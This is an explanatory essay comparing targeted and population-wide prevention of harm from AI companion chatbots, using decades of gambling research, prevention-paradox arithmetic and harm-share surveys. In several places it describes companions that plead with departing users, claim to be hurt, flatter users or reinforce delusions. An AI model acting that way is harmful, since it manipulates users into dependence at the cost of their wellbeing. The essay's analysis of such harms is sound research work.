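# Should chatbot harm prevention target vulnerable users or product design?

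## The gambling dispute and its relevance to AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, Character.ai and the Chinese service XiaoIce each have millions of active users, as Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. Many people also confide in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers did not design them as companions. Reports of harm have followed, including suicides, and people who want to prevent that harm disagree about whether to start with vulnerable users or product design.

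Targeted prevention identifies the people at highest risk and then protects or treats them. For example, a chatbot company could scan messages for signs of suicidal thinking and show a crisis line to the users who wrote them. Population-wide prevention changes the product or its availability for every user. The same company could stop its chatbot from telling any user that it feels hurt when they leave.

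Which strategy deserves more effort depends largely on what causes the harm. Vulnerability here means a trait or circumstance that raises a person's risk of harm from a product, such as mental illness, isolation or youth. A product feature is something the maker can change, such as stake size and speed in gambling, or simulated affection and memory in a chatbot. The two can also interact, when a feature raises the risk far more for some people than for others.

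Gambling researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether harm prevention should target vulnerable people or product design. They can draw on decades of surveys, experiments and changes in the law, while researchers who study AI companions have a few years of such evidence.

### How responsible gambling became the standard policy

Most Australian states and territories liberalised gambling in the 1990s. Spending surged, families suffered, and a public backlash led to the country's first independent national inquiry. The Productivity Commission, an advisory body of the Australian government, reported in 1999 that problem gamblers accounted for about a third of the industry's takings. They lost around A$12,000 a year each, compared with less than A$650 for other gamblers. The commission also found that the rate of problem gambling was related to how easily people could access gambling,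 particularly gaming machines. People who wanted to focus on vulnerable gamblers could cite the very large losses of a small group, while people who wanted to focus on the product could cite the link between problem gambling and the supply of machines.

The policy that spread was responsible gambling, which relies on informed choice by the player, self-control tools and help for people with problems. It borrowed from the alcohol trade, where American distillers had written a voluntary advertising code within months of the end of Prohibition. Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues (2015), in *Extending the RENO Model*, describe responsible gambling as an imitation of responsible drinking. They acknowledge that the programmes were meant both to answer growing public concern about excessive gambling and to deflect government oversight that could have restricted the industry.

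The approach received its best-known statement when three psychologists, Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer (2004), published *A science-based framework for responsible gambling*, the paper that introduced the Reno model. They wanted governments, companies, clinicians and community groups to agree on standards and definitions, and then to test prevention programmes scientifically. Hancock and Smith (2017), in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)*, list the assumptions underneath:

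- Gambling is a legal form of recreation, and its social benefits exceed its social costs.
- It may harm a small number of players, so programmes should mainly target problem gamblers and groups at high risk.
- The final decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs accurate information about the games to make it well.
- Gambling providers must not knowingly exploit vulnerable people.
- Anyone who proposes a protective measure should check whether it spoils the enjoyment of recreational players.

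*Charting a path towards a public health approach for gambling harm prevention* (Price, Hilbrecht and Billi, 2021) recounts how many jurisdictions adopted the Reno model. Companies developed a cruder version. Four of Britain's largest gambling firms founded the Senet Group in 2014, and its slogan, "When the Fun Stops, Stop", appeared in shop windows and on betting advertisements. *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (van Schalkwyk, Maani and colleagues, 2021) analysed the campaign's materials and broadcast interviews. In one interview, the group's chair described talking to people who had lost their homes, and concluded that nothing the industry did had made it happen and that some people were simply much more vulnerable. The chair's claims went further than the Reno model.

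The rival public health approach counts harm across the whole population and also acts on products, marketing and availability. It was published first. Price and colleagues trace it through the 1990s to a 1999 framework by David Korn and Howard Shaffer that covered every level of gambling risk. Shaffer also helped write the Reno model five years later. New Zealand put a public health approach into law with its Gambling Act of 2003.

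Australia came close to a stronger version. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), the report of a second inquiry, advised governments to preserve the benefits of gambling and aim measures at people facing significant risk. But it also recommended limiting gaming machine bets to one dollar per button press, which would have applied to every player. Hancock and Smith record that governments did not implement this limit. In September 2025, *‘Playing to extinction’* (Rintoul, McLaren and colleagues) still described responsible gambling as the dominant, orthodox discourse.

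### What each side believes

In 2019 four public health researchers argued in the *Lancet* that governments should control gambling much as they control tobacco. The reply, *Gambling Control and Public Health* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski, 2020), is the best short defence of the Reno position. It argues that addiction is a relationship between a person and an activity. If addiction were a property of the activity alone, most gamblers would become addicted, as most smokers do, but gambling disorder affects about 0.6% of the population. That rate has stayed roughly level in the United States since the mid-1970s, despite an enormous expansion of legal gambling. The vast majority of people who develop the disorder had mental health problems first.

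On this view, the player makes the final decision, companies owe players honest information, and governments have final responsibility for consumer protection law. A regulator should make sure that players know the odds, offer them ways to limit their gambling or exclude themselves, pay for treatment, and test whether these measures work. It should be slow to impose restrictions on everyone. The Reno authors ask where such restrictions would stop, given how many people also harm themselves with sugar, salt or video games.

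The steady rate of addiction is the strongest part of this case, and it counts against any simple theory that more gambling automatically means more addiction. But requiring exposure to be a "necessary and sufficient cause" of disorder sets a standard that hardly anything in public health would meet. A fast machine could raise everyone's risk a little and push only a few people into a clinical diagnosis. Earlier mental illness helps identify who is in danger, but it does not show that the machine is harmless to them.

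Public health researchers focus on the product. In *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024) describe online products that companies design to be rapid and intensive, and market using detailed data on each customer. Some of these researchers doubt that people can make informed choices while using such products. Hancock and Smith cite an argument from 2003 that machine formats nullify consent once a player is in "the zone", an absorbed state in which players have less control over their gambling. On this view, responsibility lies mainly with the companies that design and market gambling and the governments that license it. Wardle and colleagues want regulators to enforce deposit and bet limits, restrict advertising and availability, and control each product according to its risk.

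The best evidence for looking at products is that rates of problem gambling differ so much between them. Wardle and colleagues pooled surveys from around the world and estimated that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who play online casino or slot games, compared with 8.9% of those who bet on sports. This is only suggestive, because people who already have a problem may seek out online slots, which would explain part of the gap.

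The two sides often count different things, so their figures give very different impressions of the problem's size. The 0.6% in the Reno authors' argument refers to a psychiatric diagnosis. Wardle and colleagues estimate that 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problematic gambling, but they also report 448.7 million for "any risk" gambling, which includes people who occasionally experience a single symptom or bad consequence.

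Much of the survey evidence uses a scale that lies between these extremes, the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It consists of nine questions about the past year, on matters such as betting more than one could afford or feeling guilty about gambling. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and the total places a gambler in one of four groups:

| PGSI score | Group |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-problem |
| 1–2 | Low-risk |
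| 3–7 | Moderate-risk |
| 8–27 | Problem |

Price and colleagues caution that the PGSI's designers did not intend it to measure harm, although researchers regularly use it as a stand-in. This matters for the prevention paradox, the finding that most cases of a harm can come from the many people at low or moderate risk.

### Where the two sides agree

Each camp often attacks a view that the other does not hold. The Reno model's proponents concede that players do not always decide in their own best interests, and that full information is necessary but not sufficient for an informed choice. Their paper *Considering the Public Health and Reno Models* (2020) denies that the model conflicts with public health at all. Hancock and Smith, among the model's sternest critics, write that they are not against gambling and that gamblers must bear responsibility for their actions. Wardle and colleagues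 call both individual and population-level measures essential, but complain that governments have neglected the population-level ones.

So the still unresolved disagreement is about priority and burden of proof. Should a regulator leave a product alone until someone shows that it harms ordinary users, or restrict it until the maker shows that it does not? More data would help answer that, but it would not settle how much inconvenience to most users is worth accepting to protect a few.

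The two sides sometimes draw opposite lessons from the same finding. Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Gamblers' perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm*, asked 363 regular gamblers in two Australian states what causes gambling harm and how to prevent it. Most attributed the harm to personal responsibility. The Reno authors cite a similar result from a survey in New South Wales to support their emphasis on individual decisions. Marko and colleagues, however, note that the answers closely resemble industry and government slogans, and they recommend different slogans. Their survey cannot show where the beliefs came from, and gamblers' opinions about who is to blame are weak evidence of what caused the harm.

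### The harms at issue with AI companions

Four kinds of harm dominate the discussion of chatbots. One is emotional dependence, in which people rely on a chatbot for emotional needs and either find it hard to stop or turn to it in place of other support. A related worry is that time with the chatbot replaces time with friends and family. Chatbots may also reinforce delusions, for example by agreeing with a user who wrongly believes that neighbours are spying on them. The gravest concern is self-harm, including suicide.

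Knox and colleagues describe in detail how design might contribute to harm. They cite Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting it, and reports of companions that said they were hurt by or afraid of such treatment. These claims are an example of relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning chatbot conduct that invites a bond, which also includes self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Unlike a human friendship, which can fade or end, a relationship with a companion may have no built-in end, and a user who feels responsible for the companion may find leaving painful.

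The gambling dispute applies almost unchanged to AI companions. The guilt may fall mainly on lonely or anxious people, who would otherwise have formed an unhappy attachment to something else, or a program that pleads with its users may trouble many people who are neither lonely nor anxious. Knox and colleagues do not settle the question or claim to. They selected traits that a multidisciplinary group of scholars found plausibly harmful, drawing on real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and they present most of the causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

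Their definition of harm also takes design into account. A companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man whose chatbot has cheered him up might therefore still count as harmed if it also discouraged him from seeing other people and a better design would not have done so. Someone who compared his situation only with having no chatbot would conclude that it had helped him.

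### How chatbots differ from gambling

Gambling losses are measured in money, so a regulator can ask a company how much each customer lost and see which customers the money comes from. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Gambling* (2024) reports that people who gamble at harmful levels generate around 60% of losses. Chatbots leave records of hours and messages, but these measure use, not harm. Two hours a night may mean dependence in one person and a pleasant habit in another, and researchers have no agreed measure for telling the two apart.

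The contrast is easy to overstate, because gambling also does harm that money doesn't capture. Price and colleagues describe an Australian scheme that sorts harm into seven categories, including damaged relationships, emotional distress and crime. Researchers still disagree about how to add these harms up, but they can at least start with the money lost.

Chatbot features are also harder to define than those of gambling machines. A legislature can set a one-dollar stake limit, and an inspector can check whether a machine complies. Simulated affection comes in degrees and depends on the conversation, so a rule against it would have to distinguish a chatbot that claims to be in love from one that is merely kind to somebody having a bad day.

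The largest difference between gambling and AI companions is in their benefits. For most players, the benefit of gambling is entertainment, though the Reno paper cites studies suggesting that it may even be healthy for some older people. An AI companion may relieve the isolation that puts its user at risk. Knox and colleagues accept that companions might improve emotional well-being and even help people in their relationships with other humans. If that is right, a company that shuts out isolated users, or makes its chatbot colder for everyone, could take something valuable from the people it most wants to protect.

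## How personal vulnerability and product design could combine to cause harm

A company worried about its isolated users can try to find and help them, or change its chatbot for everyone. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose analysed the same choice in medicine in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He separated two questions that doctors tend to confuse: why one person gets a disease when the neighbours do not, and why the disease is common in one population and rare in another.

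The causes of differences within a group can be quite different from the causes of differences between groups. Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged civil servants in London with that of Kenyan nomads. Within each group the men varied by about the same proportion, probably for similar and mainly genetic reasons. But the whole range was higher in London, where hypertension was common, while the nomads had none. Studying why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than his colleague could not have explained the gap between the two groups.

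Rose also imagined a country in which everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people there would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because both groups would smoke the same amount. Research on chatbots could make the same mistake. If all the popular chatbots flatter their users, a comparison of harmed and unharmed users may identify loneliness, depression and youth as risk factors, but it cannot show whether flattery contributed. To find out, researchers would have to compare different chatbots, or the same chatbot before and after a change.

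### Rose's two strategies

Rose's "high-risk strategy" corresponds to targeted prevention in the chatbot debate, and the "population strategy" to population-wide prevention. Rose saw advantages in the high-risk strategy. People who learn they are at high risk have a reason to act, money goes where it can do the most good, and any side effects fall on people who have a lot to gain.

The main weakness of targeting people at high risk is that doctors are bad at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart study, 2% of the men had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors. Only 22% of them had a heart attack within five years, and they accounted for 12% of all the attacks. A large group at low risk can also produce more cases than a small group at high risk. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so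 many babies that they accounted for 51% of the cases.

The population strategy has the opposite problem, because it helps the population a lot but each person in it very little. Rose called this the prevention paradox, though gambling researchers now often use the phrase for the arithmetic behind it. When each person benefits so little, a rare side effect can outweigh the benefit. In one large trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year.

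Rose therefore thought that removing a harmful exposure, such as cigarette smoke, from a whole population is probably safe, but that anyone who wants to add something new, such as a drug, should first show that it is safe. By this test, a company would need little evidence before stopping its chatbot from claiming to be hurt, but should study automatic mental health warnings before adding them. The test is harder to apply to a chatbot's general warmth, which may both harm users and be the reason the product helps them.

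Rose concluded that the first priority should always be to find and control the causes of a high rate. That would be bad advice if the rate of a harm hardly differed between populations with very different exposure, or if a cheap test could reliably identify future victims. The Reno paper cites the steady American rate of gambling disorder, which is evidence of the first condition.

### Three routes into problem gambling

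Rose's argument does not explain how a product harms people. For gambling, the best-known account is the pathways model, which Blaszczynski and Nower (2002) proposed two years before Blaszczynski helped write the Reno model. They thought it was a mistake to look for a single explanation for all problem gambling.

Every route in the model starts with gambling that is easy to reach and socially accepted. Wins then come at unpredictable intervals and produce excitement, which the player begins to associate with the place and the machine. For an anxious player, relief from anxiety is a further reward. Gambling becomes a habit, and false beliefs about skill and luck grow stronger. Losses build up, and the player gambles more to win the money back. What differs is the kind of person who enters this process:

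- **Behaviourally conditioned gamblers** had no mental disorder beforehand. They start for fun or company, and any depression or heavy drinking is a result of their gambling.
- **Emotionally vulnerable gamblers** were already anxious or depressed, often after a difficult childhood, and they gamble to escape or change their mood.
- **Antisocial impulsivist gamblers** have similar vulnerabilities and are also highly impulsive. They start young, get worse quickly and respond poorly to treatment.

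The behaviourally conditioned group of gamblers matters most here because its members are ordinary people who develop a serious problem through exposure and habit. This group also shows why a clinic can confuse cause and effect. A depressed gambler may have started gambling because of the depression, or become depressed because of the debts.

Two decades later, Nower, Blaszczynski and Anthony tested the model in *Clarifying gambling subtypes* (2022) on 1,168 people who had sought treatment in Canada, Australia and the United States. They used a statistical method to group people with similar questionnaire answers. The largest group, with 44.3% of the sample, had the lowest average score on every risk factor, including childhood maltreatment and earlier depression. Even so, its average PGSI score of 15.5 was far into the problem range. Nower and colleagues suggest that such people may develop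 problems "simply due to exposure and continued participation". The researchers want options for setting limits to be a standard part of gambling regulation, even though two of the three have consulted for gambling operators.

The study is weaker evidence for the first route than it looks. Patients with the lowest scores in a clinic may still score high by ordinary standards, and they had to remember how they felt before their gambling became a problem. *Exploring Pathways to Gambling*, which grouped gamblers by motive, supported the model only in part. Even among people who gambled mainly to socialise, depression and use of drugs or alcohol predicted more severe gambling. To test the first route, researchers would need to assess people before they start gambling and then follow them. If nearly everyone who developed a problem had been anxious, depressed or impulsive at the outset, the first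 route would be rare or nonexistent.

Chatbots don't pay out money, so the model applies to them only partly. The part about relief applies most easily. Someone who feels less lonely after each conversation has a reason to come back, whether the loneliness is a lifelong trait or the result of a recent move.

### Why average use and heavy use may move together

The total consumption model came from alcohol research in the 1950s. *Gambling consumption and harm* (Kesaite, Wardle and Rossow, 2023) distinguishes two versions. The basic version holds that a population with higher average consumption also has more excessive consumers. The extended version adds that such a population suffers more harm.

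Most people gamble a little and a few gamble a great deal, so the distribution of gambling has a long right tail. Suppose that when the average changes, everyone's gambling rises or falls by the same proportion, so the distribution keeps its shape. If *m* is the average and *c* is the level that counts as excessive, the share of people who gamble excessively depends only on *c/m*. When *m* rises, *c/m* falls and that share grows.

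A small cut in average chatbot use can cause a much larger proportional fall in the share of very heavy users. If daily use followed an exponential distribution with an average of *m* hours, the share of users above *c* hours would be e^(−*c/m*). With an average of one hour, 1.8% of users would exceed four hours a day. Cutting the average by 10% would reduce that share to 1.2%, a fall of more than a third.

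One explanation for why the curve keeps its shape is social. According to *The total volume of gambling and the prevalence of gambling problems*, moderate gamblers influence heavy ones, and as more people take up gambling, the number of vulnerable people among them rises. A teenager may likewise try a companion chatbot because friends have, but this mechanism may be weaker for companions because people mostly use them alone.

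People on both sides of the gambling dispute could accept the model, because it does not specify who suffers the harm. Kesaite and colleagues explain that the answer depends on the risk curve, which plots a person's risk of harm against how much they consume. If the curve is a straight line, even light use adds some risk, and measures for everyone make sense. If it stays low and then rises sharply, most of the harm falls on heavy users. Surveys have measured these curves for gambling, with mixed results.

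Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues (2024) found in *The Total Consumption Model Applied to Gambling* that account records from 40,000 Norwegian gambling customers support the model. But some agreement with the model is unavoidable, because when a few people do most of the gambling, total consumption rises and falls with their number, even if moderate gamblers have no influence on them. A better test is whether light, moderate and heavy users all change together when the average changes. If the average fell and heavy users carried on as before, the model would fail for the people prevention most needs to help.

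There are known ways to break the link. From 1919 to 1955, Sweden limited how much alcohol each person could buy, which held down heavy drinking even when total consumption varied. Kesaite and colleagues expect strict personal limits on gambling losses to work similarly, and a daily time limit on a chatbot might too. People may also adapt. According to adaptation theory, harm rises when a new form of gambling is introduced, then falls as people get used to it, even if it remains available.

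### How design can discourage people from stopping

The total consumption model treats gambling as a quantity, like litres of alcohol. Newall (2025), in *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges*, looks instead at how online gambling sites encourage people to continue. Newall's taxonomy has three overlapping categories, each broader than the one before:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
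| Sludge | Friction that makes a beneficial action harder | British sites used to accept deposits instantly but delay withdrawals for days, while showing buttons that cancelled the withdrawal |
| Dark patterns | Deceptive interface design, including sludge | In one audit, 60% of sites set the reminder to take a break to its longest interval, four hours, by default |
| Dark nudges | Any design that tends to make people worse off, including dark patterns | Roulette games display past results, which cannot help anyone predict the next spin but encourage the belief that a streak must end |

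The features rely on common habits of mind, such as accepting a default, so they could affect people with no particular vulnerability. Gambling sites can also test small changes on customers and keep whichever version makes them bet more.

Newall admits that researchers mostly do not know how much these features change behaviour. Audits can count the features but cannot measure their effects, and some that look unfair may have little effect. If people gambled as much as before when experiments removed a feature, that feature would be a poor target for harm prevention, however dishonest it was.

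Some chatbot behavior looks similar to dark nudges in gambling. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user who says goodbye makes leaving harder, much as slow withdrawals of money do for gamblers. But Newall argues that gambling suits this kind of analysis partly because its harms are well established and rise with the money lost. Whether a companion's features, such as memory or affection, make users worse off is often disputed, and calling them dark nudges assumes that they do.

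### When the product changes the person

People may bring vulnerabilities to a product, but the product may also cause or worsen them. Field and Gaskell (2025) make this point about gambling in *Reducing gambling harm requires a balanced focus*, a short commentary on Newall's paper. Psychologists often find that people with a gambling addiction have poor self-control, decide too quickly or place too much value on continuing to gamble. They usually treat these characteristics as stable, but a man who seems impulsive after five years on fast slot machines may have been much less impulsive before he started playing them.

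They predict that more noticeable and better designed safety messages would make stopping seem more valuable, and that messages saying gambling is fun would make continuing seem more valuable. Experiments could test both predictions. They want research to give products and surroundings the same weight as individual differences, but they prefer stronger regulation as a remedy because they believe patients and therapists should not have to make up for harmful design.

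Their commentary contains no new data. They think it is probably not a coincidence that gambling harm increased in many countries as online gambling spread, but many other things changed in those years. Their view would lose support if people showed the same deficits before they ever gambled, and if those deficits did not grow with exposure or differ between users of fast and slow products.

In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027, in press) observe that the law protects vulnerable people by identifying them in advance, for instance as children or members of a protected group. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. A healthy, employed adult who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot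 over six months may fit none of these categories.

Teo and colleagues call this emergent vulnerability, and they describe several ways it could develop. A chatbot that agrees with everything can become an "echo chamber of one", with no friend present to object. Users may start looking after the chatbot's supposed needs to their own detriment. Once they are attached, the company can raise the price, change the companion's personality or shut the companion down. Teo and colleagues also cite an analysis of a Reddit community in which people had formed emotional bonds with chatbots over time without setting out to do so.

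Users also influence the product. Developers train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer, and people who want comfort often prefer reassurance. A chatbot can therefore become more flattering without anyone at the company intending it. The company can still change this behavior, but laws against dark patterns are generally written for cases where somebody intended to take advantage of the user.

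It is hard to tell an emergent vulnerability from a hidden one. When a seemingly healthy user becomes dependent, the chatbot may have created a weakness or exposed one that no questionnaire had caught. There would be little need for the concept of emergent vulnerability if information collected at sign-up could predict almost everyone who later came to harm. Otherwise, a list of vulnerable users drawn up in advance would miss people whether their weakness was new or hidden. That would rule out relying on a single screening, but a company could keep checking for signs of trouble, just as doctors would have to test cholesterol repeatedly because, as Rose noted, it changes over a lifetime.

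### Comparing the two strategies

The number of people harmed in a group depends on the group's size as well as its members' risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100,000 people use a companion chatbot. If 5% of them are vulnerable and have a 10% risk of harm each year, while the other 95,000 have a 1% risk, the company can expect 500 cases a year among the vulnerable users and 950 among the rest.

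It could screen its users. If screening finds 60% of the vulnerable people and the help they receive halves their risk, it prevents 150 cases. Or the company could change the design in a way that cuts everyone's risk by 20%. That prevents 290 cases, of which 100 are among vulnerable users. But if the other users' risk is only 0.1%, the ranking reverses:

| | Others' risk is 1% | Others' risk is 0.1% |
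|---|---|---|
| Cases among vulnerable users | 500 | 500 |
| Cases among other users | 950 | 95 |
| Cases prevented by screening | 150 | 150 |
| Cases prevented by the design change | 290 | 119 |

Screening prevents 30% of the cases among vulnerable users, while the design change prevents 20% of all cases. The design change therefore prevents more cases when vulnerable users account for less than two-thirds of the total. With these figures, that happens when the other users' risk is above about 0.26%. Nobody could tell from news reports about the worst cases whether that risk is 0.1% or 1%.

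The calculation assumes that the design change reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. But a feature may affect some people's risk more than others', which is called an interaction effect. Suppose a chatbot pleads with users who want to leave, and this is especially bad for vulnerable people, so that removing it cuts their risk by 30% and other people's by 20%. The design change then prevents 169 cases even when the others' risk is 0.1%, which is again more than screening prevents. Harm that falls mostly on vulnerable people can therefore be a good reason to change the product for everyone. Randomised experiments can look for interaction effects by testing a feature on different kinds of user.

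Researchers also need to say whether they are measuring the interaction in relative or absolute risk. If vulnerable users start with a 10% risk and everyone else with 1%, a design change that cuts every user's risk by 20% shows no interaction in relative terms, but it lowers a vulnerable user's risk by two percentage points and anyone else's by only 0.2.

Comparing the two approaches only by the number of cases they prevent treats a suicide and a month of mild dependence as equal, and it leaves out side effects. In the first version of the example, screening prevents one case for every 20 vulnerable people it finds, while the design change prevents one for every 345 users. If the new design made the chatbot colder, and this harmed three in every 1,000 users, the change would cause 300 cases and prevent 290.

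Rose thought the two strategies seldom had to compete. If the company used both, and each worked as well as it does alone, they would prevent 410 of the 1,450 cases.

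## Surveys and usage data on how harm is spread across users

In the hypothetical companion chatbot example, the better strategy depended on how much of the harm fell on people who were not especially vulnerable. Gambling researchers have spent about a decade trying to measure the same share for gambling. Depending on the method, they attribute between 15% and about half of the harm to problem gamblers, the people who score 8 or more on the PGSI.

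### Weighing harm by lost quality of life

A problem gambler usually suffers more than a low-risk gambler, so counting the people in each group is not enough to show how harm is spread between them. *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016) measured harm as lost quality of life, using a method epidemiologists use to compare diseases. The scale runs from 0, which means no loss, to 1, which means a life no better than death. A year lived with a loss of 0.2 is equivalent to losing a fifth of a healthy year.

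To estimate the losses, Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2017, *What is the harm?*) asked gamblers and people close to gamblers how gambling had affected them, and turned the answers into 798 short descriptions. Then 786 members of the public and 51 experts who work with gamblers rated the descriptions. In one task, raters traded length of life against quality. If a rater thinks ten years in the described state are worth only eight years in full health, the loss is 0.2.

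The average loss came to 0.44 for problem gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.13 for low-risk gamblers. The researchers multiplied each figure by the size of the group in a 2014 survey of 13,554 adults in Victoria:

| PGSI group | Loss per person | Share of adults | Healthy years lost per 100 adults | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 0.44 | 0.8% | 0.35 | 15% |
| Moderate-risk | 0.29 | 2.8% | 0.81 | 35% |
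| Low-risk | 0.13 | 8.9% | 1.16 | 50% |

In the Australian state of Victoria, a problem gambler lost more than three times as much healthy life to gambling as a low-risk gambler. But there were eleven low-risk gamblers for every problem gambler, so the low-risk group lost more in total, a pattern known as the prevention paradox. Across the state, gambling harm amounted to 101,675 healthy years lost annually, about two-thirds of the figure for major depression.

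Each group's share of the harm depends on its size as well as its losses per person. The Victorian Responsible Gambling Foundation, which published the report, later found that low-risk gambling had fallen to 6.7% of adults by 2018, while the other two groups had not changed significantly. If losses per person stayed the same, the low-risk group's share of the harm would drop from 50% to about 43%.

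*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Blackman and colleagues that used a different method and got nearly the same answer as the original calculation. The study used gamblers' ratings of their own wellbeing, with non-problem gamblers as the baseline. The gaps in wellbeing implied that problem gamblers bore 15.3% of the harm, moderate-risk gamblers 38.5% and low-risk gamblers 46.2%.

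The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Both methods multiply a loss by the same very unequal group sizes, so even rough estimates of the losses can produce similar shares of harm. Browne also worked on both studies. And a gap in wellbeing does not show that gambling caused it, since unhappy people may be more likely to gamble.

### The objection that a low threshold guarantees the paradox

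The psychologists Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King brought the prevention paradox into the gambling debate in 2017 to warn researchers against applying it without "some meaningful threshold" for what counts as harm. Low-risk gamblers are so numerous that, if the threshold is low enough, most of the people counted as harmed will always come from the lower-risk groups.

A 2018–19 survey in Victoria shows how strong this effect can be. It used the Short Gambling Harms Screen, which asks ten yes-or-no questions about harms such as regrets and reduced savings. Every problem gambler reported at least one harm, as did 59.4% of moderate-risk gamblers, 29.2% of low-risk gamblers and 4.3% of gamblers who scored zero on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), meaning they showed no sign of a problem. But the zero-score group is much larger than the others. Multiplying each group's rate by its size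 shows that about 38% of harmed gamblers had a PGSI score of zero and only 11% were problem gamblers.

Hwang, So and colleagues (2024), in *National burden of gambling in Japan*, counted harm in a similar way. They gave 3,063 gamblers a checklist of 72 possible harms and adjusted the results to match the Japanese population. In five of the six areas of life they examined, over 60% of the people who reported any harm were non-problem or low-risk gamblers. They concluded that Japan should minimise harm across the whole population. But their count gives the same weight to someone with slightly lower savings as to someone who has lost everything, so it cannot show which gamblers bear most of the suffering.

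Delfabbro and King also doubt that all the items on such checklists are harms. *Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (Delfabbro, King and Georgiou, 2022) distinguishes harm from opportunity cost, which is what people give up when they choose one activity over another. Spending $50 at a casino leaves someone with $50 less for other things, but so does spending it on a concert. The objection has some force, because the two most common answers in the Victorian survey were less spending money and lower savings.

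In *Measuring Gambling Harm* (2021), Delfabbro, Georgiou and King surveyed an online panel of 554 gamblers, who could say how far gambling was responsible for each harm instead of answering yes or no. The researchers then tried several threshold rules for deciding who counted as harmed. The proportion of harm in each Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) group depended greatly on the rule.

### How Browne and colleagues reply

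Browne and colleagues have answered the objection partly by citing, in their 2021 review, a study of 1,742 people in Victoria that examined five items critics had dismissed as not real harms. People who reported any of the five had lower wellbeing and more psychological distress, while gamblers who reported no harms at all were doing as well as people who did not gamble. This suggests that the mild items identify people whose lives are going worse, though it does not show that having less in savings made them unhappy.

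In an Australian sample, low- and moderate-risk gamblers together accounted for most cases of the majority of harms on a 72-item checklist, including serious ones such as job loss, the end of a relationship and domestic violence due to gambling. If that is right, the prevention paradox does not depend on counting trivial harms. But survey respondents judged for themselves whether gambling had caused each harm, and a small share of mistaken answers in a very large group can add up to many cases.

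Browne and colleagues mainly reply that measuring harm doesn't require a threshold. They concede that researchers can generate "any number of answers" about the paradox by choosing which outcomes to count. They prefer to measure harm by degree, as the Victorian calculation does, and add up the losses.

This removes the threshold, but the result then depends on the loss of quality of life assigned to low-risk gamblers, which was 0.13 in Victoria. A score of 1 is enough to put someone in this group, so a gambler who sometimes felt guilty during the past year would qualify. It is hard to believe that such a person has typically lost an eighth of their quality of life. Raters may have struggled to imagine a life from a short description of its problems, and may have compared it with perfect health, which few people have.

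### A more cautious estimate

In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) produced a later estimate that avoids these difficulties. They asked 2,603 Australian gamblers about their own health and everyday functioning and converted the answers to the same 0-to-1 scale. They weighted the sample so that people with and without gambling problems had similar backgrounds, and adjusted for alcohol, drugs, smoking and diagnosed mental disorders, which could have lowered people's health independently of gambling.

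The losses shrank to 0.099 for problem gamblers, 0.051 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.005 for low-risk gamblers. The last figure was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers caution that the two methods differ too much for a direct comparison of the losses, but the shares of harm also changed:

| Source of the estimate | Low-risk | Moderate-risk | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of written descriptions | 50.2% | 34.5% | 15.2% |
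| Gamblers' ratings of their wellbeing | 46.2% | 38.5% | 15.3% |
| Gamblers' own health, with adjustments | 14.6% | 52.6% | 32.8% |

Adjusting for mental disorders could hide some of the harm from gambling, because gambling debts can make people depressed. Without the adjustments, the losses were somewhat larger, but the shares would hardly change, at about 15%, 51% and 34%.

Low-risk gamblers' share of the harm is still very uncertain. Given the study's margin of error, the true loss for a low-risk gambler could be anything from zero to about 0.017. At the upper end, low-risk gamblers would bear a little over a third of the harm. The health questionnaire may also miss some harm, since it covers pain and physical functioning, which even serious gambling problems might not affect.

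The best of these studies supports a weaker version of the paradox. About two-thirds of the harm falls outside the problem group, but most of that falls on moderate-risk gamblers, who made up 3.5% of gamblers in the survey used for the calculation. A programme that reached both moderate-risk and problem gamblers could cover around 85% of the harm while dealing with fewer than 5% of gamblers. This supports targeted prevention, provided that these gamblers can be identified.

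### Severe harms are more concentrated

The most serious harms fall more heavily on problem gamblers. Browne and colleagues report that in a New South Wales population survey that asked about 21 moderate to severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half of them. In Finland, people with less severe problems controlling their gambling experienced most of the financial, emotional and work-related harm. But most of the damage to health and relationships, and most of the criminal and other antisocial behaviour, occurred among people with more severe problems.

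*Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* (Raybould, Larkin and Tunney, 2021) reviewed 59 studies and found that lower-risk gamblers experienced most of the harms, but the most severe harms were most common among problem gamblers.

Policymakers who mainly want to prevent suicides and bankruptcies therefore have more reason to focus on a small group than those who want to reduce all the unhappiness that gambling causes. But even if New South Wales had cured every problem gambler, around half of the moderate to severe harms would have remained.

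### What risk curves show

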